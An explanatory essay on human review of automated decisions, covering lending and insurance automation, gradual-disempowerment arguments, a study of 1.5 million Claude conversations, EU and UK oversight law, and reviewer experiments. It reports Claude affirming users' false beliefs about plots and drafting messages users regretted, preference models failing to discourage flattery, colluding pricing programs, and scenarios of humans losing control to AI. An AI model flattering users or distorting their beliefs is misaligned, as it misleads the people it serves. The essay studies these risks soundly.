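A machine can be right more often than people and still fail badly when conditions change. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to human or machine underwriting. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complicated ones, where one might have expected human judgement to help.

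*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) compared similar loans that lenders' own rules had sent to either a person or a machine. After the pandemic hit, defaults on the automated loans rose relative to those on the others, especially among high-risk borrowers. Lenders that kept some human underwriting also coped better than fully automated ones. This doesn't show that people made better decisions over the whole period. It also doesn't show that they would have caught the machine's mistakes as reviewers, because they were deciding on loans themselves rather than approving a machine's proposals.

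Errors of this kind tend to go in the same direction. Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, estimated that a one-point rise in unemployment increased the risk of default by 16% in 2006 but by only 3% after 2020. If unemployment rose, a lender still using the 2006 figure would overestimate the risk for all its borrowers at once.

Such a pattern is hard to see in a single case. Suppose Dana's software handles 10,000 claims, and its only errors are 200 wrongly refused claims from one flooded town. It is 98% accurate overall but wrong about every claim from that town. Dana might see a few of those claims among hundreds of others, while someone counting refusals by town would quickly notice the problem. Correlated errors are therefore mainly a reason to monitor results across many cases and to keep people who can decide without the machine.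 Very large individual errors are a better reason for case-by-case review, since it is reasonable to spend an hour on a $5 million claim, even with a few false alarms.

### Decisions without a correct answer

The error condition assumes that somebody can say which decisions were wrong. But many decisions depend on what people want as well as on prediction, and Agrawal and colleagues call this part judgement. For example, in Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable to following the score if one unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as one new offence by a released person. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better, and no statistical method can determine what the ratio should be.

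But this doesn't mean that every judge should choose her own ratio, since two defendants with the same record could then get different decisions from different judges. A legislature or court system can debate the ratio in public and apply it to everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this higher level of human control being "over the loop", where people set the objectives and review overall performance.

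Values also do little to justify overriding the machine when the aim is already settled. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge whose overrides increased misconduct at the same release rate couldn't defend them by citing other goals.

The case for human control of individual decisions is stronger when the relevant values belong to the person affected, or when nobody can state them in advance. A patient may prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital. Software might predict that preference correctly, but the patient still has a right to choose. This argument supports the patient's authority, but not necessarily that of the doctor who signs off the treatment. The last payment from Dana's hardship fund is different because the reasons do not settle which family should get it.

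### Someone who can answer for the decision

A person who loses a job, a benefit or their liberty may want somebody to explain the decision, listen to their side and change it if it was wrong. That need remains even if the machine is usually accurate, because it may have been wrong in their case, and they can't tell from its average accuracy whether it was.

Sign-off meets this need only if the reviewer understands the decision and has the power to change it. Otherwise it just gives people someone to blame, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition implies. Sign-off may even weaken accountability. The economist Albright found that when an algorithm recommended lenient bail, judges' lenient decisions in marginal cases rose by 30% to 40%. One explanation consistent with the results is that judges risked less by being lenient because the recommendation reduced their liability for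 mistakes.

The need for an answer is a good reason to let people bring a case to somebody with real authority, but it doesn't require that person to approve every undisputed case. Review on request may also be more accurate than review of every case, because people often know when a decision about them rests on a false fact. If 20% of disputed decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors, she can wrongly overturn up to 12.5% of the right decisions before her mistakes outnumber her corrections. For undisputed decisions, that limit might be 1% or less.

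Appeals miss many errors, though. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and nobody complains when the insurer wrongly pays a claim. Someone also has to be accountable for the whole system, including the errors that nobody appeals.

Keeping a human involved need not make decisions much worse. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which a banker had the final say over AI-based investment advice. The results did not support the concern that the banker would override the AI inefficiently.

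### The power to stop or correct a system

The power to stop a machine, like a fire extinguisher, may be worth having even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose an insurer's software has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would lose $50 million, and that stopping the software promptly would prevent 80% of the loss. The power to stop it is then worth an average of $400,000 a year. The software's usual accuracy affects that figure only if it makes the failure less likely or less damaging.

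This supports control over the whole system rather than sign-off on individual decisions. Dana can reject one claim at a time, but she can't switch off the software or change the rule behind its mistakes. The power to stop a system is also much less useful if nobody can tell when to use it, as happened at Knight Capital, or if the business can no longer run without the system.

The power to correct a system also protects against misjudging how good it is. The claim that a machine decides better is about particular cases, over a certain period and by a certain measure of success, and it can stop being true. To find out whether it has, an organisation needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine.

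Having a person decide some cases can provide that evidence, even if the person is less accurate than the software. Suppose Dana decides a random sample of claims each week without seeing the software's answers, and normally disagrees with it on 11% of them. When they disagree, she will usually be wrong, so the insurer shouldn't automatically adopt her answers. But if she disagrees on 25% one week, and a second person working separately does too, something has probably changed in the claims or the software, and somebody should find out what.

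## Do many small losses of control add up?

An insurer may be right to let software settle most claims, as long as somebody keeps checking the results. The same may be true of a bank deciding on loans or a ministry deciding on benefits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how such choices could each be reasonable yet together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change the rules.

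*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many small losses of control could permanently end humanity's influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. In the more familiar takeover stories, AI systems suddenly outwit people or turn on them together.

### Why institutions have needed people

Votes and consumer choice partly explain why large institutions serve people as well as they do, but Kulveit and colleagues think the arrangement has been stable only because institutions need people. A company needs workers, who can strike or leave. A government needs taxes on their wages, and soldiers and clerks who consent to carry out its orders. This dependence gives both a reason to treat people tolerably, even without concern for their welfare. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem from the career-advice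 organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that institutions also start wars and pollute rivers, so the claim is only that they have served people on balance.

AI weakens that need. If software does the work, a company loses little when its staff walk out, and a state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue. AI also removes a constraint on culture. A culture that stopped people from working and feeding themselves would have died out, but an automated economy could keep going whatever people believed.

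Competition can push managers to go along with the trend even if they dislike it. Suppose half of an insurance market keeps people like Dana in charge of claims and grows by 2% a year, while the other half lets software decide and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the firms that kept people in charge have 18% of the market, and after 40 years less than 5%, although no firm has changed its policy. But if keeping people in charge lowers growth by only half a percentage point (9.5% against 10%), those firms still have about 48% after 20 years. The argument therefore depends on a large and lasting gap in growth, which may exist in trading but is less obvious in a hospital.

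The first firms and politicians to adopt AI would feel more powerful, according to 80,000 Hours, and their rivals would copy them. Later, a board might overrule its AI and see the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. Officials might find that they no longer understood the systems behind a public service well enough to change them.

A government could protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If this weakens the law, they have more to spend next time. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* reports that Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry's past influence on politics and culture as an analogy.

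How badly this ends depends on how strongly one loss leads to the next. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy on some 100-point scale, and each loss works its way through politics and culture and comes back as a further loss *r* times as large. The total loss is

10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … = 10/(1 − *r*).

The total loss is 20 points if *r* is 0.5 and 50 points if *r* is 0.8. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. If voters respond to the first loss by taking some power back, *r* is negative, and at −0.5 the total loss is less than 7 points. Nobody has a figure for *r*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues list finding the tipping points among their research priorities.

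### Where the authority goes

Individual losses of control don't simply add up to a loss for humanity, because when one person loses control of a decision, another may gain it. If a thousand reviewers like Dana lose their say to one executive, people as a whole have as much authority as before, but far fewer of them hold it.

*Human Empowerment in an AI Society* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people often confuse. Power can concentrate in a few hands, humans in general can lose influence, or everyone can get stuck in a system that nobody wanted, like countries in an arms race. For automated decisions, these roughly correspond to authority passing to the systems' owners and designers, to the AI systems themselves, or to nobody.

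Firms and clinics provide good evidence that authority passes to owners and designers. Uber's fraud rules, Cigna's list of diagnoses and the cut-off for a second reader in breast screening all settled many cases in advance. Somebody had set each rule and could have changed it.

AI systems also have real authority over some decisions already, such as which commands may run in Claude Code's auto mode. But the developer can switch the mode off, and Anthropic can change the model behind it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence or a temporary loss of control like Knight Capital's wouldn't qualify. The evidence from firms, markets and clinics shows people handing decisions over, but it can't show that they would be unable to take them back.

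The case where nobody holds authority is the hardest to identify. A doctor may trust the software because the hospital bought it, the hospital may trust it because doctors check it, and the vendor may tell both that the final decision is the doctor's. Nobody has then decided that the error rate is acceptable. The unclear accountability that managers complained of in the OECD's survey may be a mild form of this. The colluding programs in Dou and colleagues' simulation came closer to having nobody in charge, but in a real market their owners could shut them down. A company may also find it convenient to say that "the system" decided when someone at the company wrote the rule, so an investigator should look for that person before concluding that nobody is in charge.

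### Would owners and voters lose control?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects power to concentrate among a few people, rather than be lost by everyone. If AI does all the work, people lose their wages, but capital income still goes to its human owners, and governments can tax what AI systems earn. The heads of a few leading states and companies would keep their formal authority and have strong reasons to stop competing before they lost it, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. Davidson calls his notes rough, and guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that does what people intend) is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

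Kulveit answered in the comments that formal power can stop being real power. British officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name. Centuries ago, the monarch had a lot of say in those taxes and could use the money, but now he has very little. Owners of AI companies might likewise receive income in name without controlling much. Their property would also depend on a state willing to enforce it. Another reply on Kulveit's behalf compared people without wages to pensioners. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

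Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The example shows that formal and real authority can remain separate for a very long time. It is weaker evidence that the powerful would give up real authority without a fight, and in Britain that authority went to other people, as Davidson would predict.

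Another co-author of the paper thinks some of today's leaders would knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Rivals might have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate could also fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson replies that there are few enough leaders to reach a deal, though he grants that misaligned AI would make this much harder.

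He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might look after their interests better than existing institutions do. He suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent them politically. Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country is heading towards dictatorship. This is a good reply to the idea that alignment alone solves the problem, but it doesn't rule out giving each citizen an AI. That remedy depends on whether companies would sell AI that tells people things they don't want to hear. Davidson, arguing the other side as strongly as he can, imagines that they wouldn't, because customers prefer flattery.

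Other writers disagree more widely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects humans to lose control by default even if AI does what its users and developers want, and thinks they would be unlikely to survive for long afterward. According to a comment on that essay, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger consider this a real problem but not an existential threat by itself. 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of these scenarios is very uncertain.

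Davidson thinks a slow process would at least give people time to understand it and respond, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that small decreases in control might go unnoticed until people had already ceded their authority. Noticing them would require a way to measure them.

### What researchers have measured so far

EconoTimes notes that Kulveit and colleagues gave no probability or timetable. They proposed tracking AI's use in law and policy and its share of economic output, cultural content and major corporate decisions. These figures would be useful, but they measure activity rather than influence. For example, people could have more control over a ministry where AI does 90% of the work, if parliament changes the rules every year, than over one where AI does 10% under rules that nobody dares to change.

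Theorists have tried to define a person's power and its loss. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures the gap between what a person could have attained at the start and what she attains after an AI has advised her. It assigns zero influence to an adviser whose messages change nothing. Neither definition comes with data from real institutions.

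Some of the other evidence is opinion, such as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts that includes loss of human agency among its risks. One expert in it worried that delegating to the same few tools would increase their owners' influence. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies. In the AI applications it examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. This change in duties could come with more authority or less.

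The largest body of data comes from private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to draft her comment on a building project, and send a draft that misstates her position. Following good advice doesn't count as disempowerment, and neither does losing a skill she no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars.

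One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the ratings mostly concern the *potential* for disempowerment. A separate check looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as regret.

| | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
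| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | 0.01% to 0.1% each |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user's value judgements had become distorted | none found |

In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that spies or relatives were plotting against them. In others, users sent their partners messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Such cases are rare, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs.

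Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, a measure that would treat "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that error alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the top figure in the table. Other errors lower the rates. The screening model missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, and a user who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation in isolation, and other companies' assistants may behave differently.

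They looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the high-risk topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and they may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

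User ratings bear on Davidson's question about flattery, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training on such ratings could create the kind of feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe for agents. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers changed the rate of such replies little. This is a better result than the ratings would suggest, but it also means that the preference model's scores did little to discourage disempowering replies.

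Sharma and colleagues suggest how these conversations could lead to Kulveit's scenario. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams are faster but express their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what anyone wants. The study doesn't test this. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The study is therefore much better evidence about how people handle personal matters, such as a breakup, than about how they run a company or a ministry.

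To test the larger claim, researchers would have to follow institutions for years, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* calls for longitudinal studies of this kind. They could check, for example, whether a ministry that automates a benefit this year can still change the rules in 2031, how long the change takes, and whether anyone outside the vendor knows how to make it.

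## Can the law make human review real?

The EU and the UK already regulate the role a person plays in automated decisions, but their laws differ on whether that person must make the decision or only needs to be able to correct it.

### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

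On that view, nobody could have given OQ a full explanation, because SCHUFA had decided nothing and lenders generally don't know how a score is produced. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. Although the banks had formal authority, SCHUFA had much of the real authority, and the ruling attached legal duties to that authority.

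SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice left the German court to check whether Germany's law on scoring qualified. It also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

After this ruling, a company can't escape Article 22 just by having somebody else make the final decision. But the Court did not define "strongly". A bank that turns down nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score or may have its own reasons to refuse them. Its refusal rate doesn't show which, just as Dana's approval rate doesn't show why she approves. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another, whereas Dana's insurer runs its own software and employs its own reviewer.

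### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act currently requires developers to design *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can effectively oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely.

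These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. However, Article 14 does not limit how many cases a reviewer handles per day or protect her if she says no. On automation bias, it requires only that she can "remain aware" of the tendency, but a person can know about the bias and still have it. Even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice.

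Baum and Laux point out that many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop. Baum and Laux think Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can correct the process from outside. An insurer that has Dana decide every claim might therefore satisfy the GDPR but still lack the overseer that the AI Act requires.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, untrained people missed 21% of the false matches from the strictest settings. If two such people made mistakes independently of each other, both would miss only about 4%. But each would also reject 33% of the true matches, so together they would confirm only about 45%. Trained staff should do better, although two people looking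 at the same pair of similar faces may well make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule if they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, but the EU postponed them. The new dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

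Regulators will then have to decide what counts as effective oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist asks whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Dana's employer could pass without her catching a single error. In an experiment, overseers supervise the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and correctly override. Experiments produce real evidence but require specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using experiments when a checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

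### Protection for the reviewer

The Platform Work Directive deals more directly with the pressures on a reviewer. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. A platform could no longer let software suspend a driver and have staff review the case later.

Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. They may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these people for doing that job. This helps a reviewer who would otherwise approve bad proposals because she fears trouble with her manager, although a platform might still give her more cases than she can read.

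Platforms must give workers written reasons for a suspension or dismissal by the day it takes effect. Workers can discuss the decision with a contact person and request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. These rights apply whether software made the decision or only supported it. The fourth driver in the Amsterdam case had no right to learn about the algorithm because an employee had interviewed him, but under these rules he would at least have been entitled to reasons. Courts must also be able to order platforms to disclose confidential evidence, which should make it harder for them to withhold information by claiming it is a trade secret.

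Reviews of this kind could correct many mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing.

But EU governments first have to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries with laws in place. Eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistleblowers.

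### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK has made it easier to automate decisions. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that meaningful involvement in practice requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making*, also let a minister specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

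The consequences of failing the test have changed too. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). A British insurer can now let software refuse many claims on its own if customers can contest the refusal and ask for a person to intervene. The legal charity Public Law Project had objected to this change in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, saying people would lose an existing right for every decision that doesn't use "special category" data, such as health records.

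One advantage of the British approach is that a company that can automate openly has less reason to pay someone to click "approve". It can use its reviewers for disputed cases, where they are more likely to find errors. But a company can still avoid the safeguards by claiming that its staff are meaningfully involved. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO contacted more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on recruitment tools, without effective human oversight.

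The EU may move partly in the same direction. FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* notes that the European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 proposed changes to the GDPR as well as the AI Act. The draft would let companies use the exception for contracts even where a person could have made the decision. Unless the EU adopts that change, the current Article 22 continues to apply.

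| Law | Must a person make the decision? | What if the review is only a formality? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | The decision counts as automated and is unlawful without an exception |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Usually not, but a person must be able to override or stop the system | Unclear until standards define effective oversight |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, to restrict, suspend or close an account | Probably a breach, with fines up to the GDPR maximum |
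| UK Act | Usually not | The decision counts as automated, which is usually lawful with safeguards |

### Green's case against oversight rules

All these laws rely to some extent on people being able to catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks most oversight rules take this ability for granted. He surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them.

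He argues that these rules can not only fail but also do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. Suppose a ministry wants to use software that wrongly refuses 5% of benefit applications. Parliament objects, so the ministry adds a reviewer who catches one error in ten, and parliament agrees. The ministry now wrongly refuses 4.5% of applications, but without the promise of a reviewer, parliament might not have allowed the software at all. When the wrongful refusals come to light, the ministry and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little control over the system.

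*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to descriptions of a "human in the loop" that make a system sound safe without evidence of what the human changes, and compares them to greenwashing.

Green would require a public body to justify using an algorithm for a given kind of decision, and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the body could not go ahead without approval. Once the algorithm was in use, the body would also have to track how staff override it. If tests showed that reviewers rarely caught errors, the ministry in the example could no longer present human review as a safeguard.

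### What can be said for the existing rules

Existing law has sometimes prevented the evasion that Green describes. In the Uber appeal, the court refused to accept a reviewer's presence as proof of a real review, and the drivers could bring that claim only because Article 22 existed. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice placed duties on the company that produced the score, even though someone else made the final decision. Green's criticism applies best to rules that require only that a human be present.

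The AI Act also gives developers of high-risk systems duties on accuracy, data and risk management. Human oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for the risks that remain after those duties are met, so a developer shouldn't be able to make up for a poor error rate by adding a reviewer. Some reviewers do well, such as the one in ten bail judges who beat the algorithm. A person who has lost a job or a benefit also needs somebody who can reconsider their case, which a test before adoption can't provide.

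Green's proposal would have drawbacks too. A ministry would have to prove that its software and reviewers work, but could keep a bad manual process without proving anything. If officials get 10% of 100,000 applications wrong each year and the software would get 5% wrong, delaying the software by a year means 5,000 extra mistakes. A fair test would compare both processes.

Even so, Green is right that organizations using these systems should have to prove that human review works. In the Uber case, the first court accepted the company's description of its own procedure, and the drivers didn't win their appeal until two years later. Regulators can ask for better evidence without new legislation by interpreting "effectively" in the AI Act and "meaningful" in the UK Act as requiring it.

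### What a regulator could ask for

The easiest evidence to collect is the time a reviewer spends on each case. If a file takes at least four minutes to read, a reviewer who signs off 200 a day would need more than 13 hours to read them all. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per case is enough to rule out a proper reading. But a long review time doesn't prove that the review was careful, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

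A record of overturned decisions is more informative, especially if it includes the reviewer's reasons and whether the organisation followed her decision. The Amsterdam appeal court looked for something similar in the Uber case. A regulator shouldn't set a target, though. If it expected reviewers to overturn 3% of decisions, an employer could tell staff to reach that figure, and they could do so by overturning decisions at random. To find out how often the reviewer was right, someone independent would have to reassess a sample of the cases she upheld and overturned.

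An auditor could measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors among ordinary cases and stopping them before they affected anyone. Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If she catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to 67% to 89%. The auditor would have to spread the errors out, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. At one planted error per 100 claims, Dana would take five weeks to review 50 planted errors. The auditor should also report the reviewer's false rejection rate.

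Langer and colleagues note that it is also unclear how often to repeat such tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. A regulator could reserve the tests for decisions that do serious harm when wrong. Small employers might ask the vendor to do the testing, but a catch rate from well-rested testers in the vendor's office would be poor evidence of what Dana would catch on a Friday afternoon.

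## Which designs keep a person in control?

An insurer can learn from a test that Dana misses half of the software's errors, but it still has to work out what to change. She might miss them because the software answers first, errors are rare, they don't appear on her screen, she has too little time, or saying no gets her into trouble. Researchers have tested some of the possible remedies in randomised trials, but others are little more than sensible suggestions.

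### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Hiding the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own should prevent anchoring. Dana would read the claim, choose "pay" or "refuse", and then see the software's proposal, after which she could still change her mind. Designs like this, which make people think before they can accept a machine's answer, are called *cognitive forcing*.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 participants. People looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others used a forcing design, such as choosing an ingredient before seeing the suggestion or waiting for it to appear. When the AI was wrong,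 people in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately, and found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%.

People who worked without AI found the right ingredient on the same questions 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a bit less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The three designs also did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two.

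Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested judging first on a harder problem, an AI that gradually fails. The 48 participants, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had actually set its answers by hand so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

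Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it. Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so these figures are also the rates at which participants caught the AI's errors.

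In the group that judged first, participants' initial answers did not get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated. But after seeing the AI's wrong answers, they gave up some of their own better ones. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the machine. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly whether anything had changed.

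The trial had 24 people in each group, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. A real fault would probably also be subtler than a fall to zero, and a doctor with a patient in the room has more information than a recording provides. But the trial undermines the idea that an independent first answer is enough. If Dana believes the software is nearly always right, she can form her own view and then defer to the software anyway.

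Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, also found no benefit from having the person answer before the AI. Seventy American clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders may be due to chance, because the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points.

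It also exposed a design flaw. In the version where clinicians went first, the AI received their answers before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. The AI can therefore also anchor on the clinician, so a system meant to give a second opinion should not see the clinician's answers before giving its own.

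*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similarly discouraging result from psychiatry. In an experiment with 373 people, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Judging first took Everett's clinicians about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among those who followed the instructions. It would add more time to Dana's work, because she would have to read every file as if the software didn't exist, and the insurer presumably bought the software to save that reading. Having her judge first on only a random sample of claims would take less time. It would still produce independent answers to compare with the software's, and Schlicker and colleagues think it might help preserve skills.

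### Showing where to look

Some reviewers miss errors because checking takes too much effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Participants seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the effort of relying on the AI. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the maze. So a paragraph explaining why the software refused a claim may not help Dana much, but a link that opens the invoice at the conflicting date could save her most of the work of checking.

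Qazi and colleagues, who had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to doctors in Pakistan, tested a remedy of this kind in a second trial in 2026. They gave physicians cues, drawn from three other AI models, about how accurate the AI's advice was. In this trial of 72 participants, the cues raised scores by 7.6 points, which is a useful gain and more than judging first achieved in either trial with clinicians.

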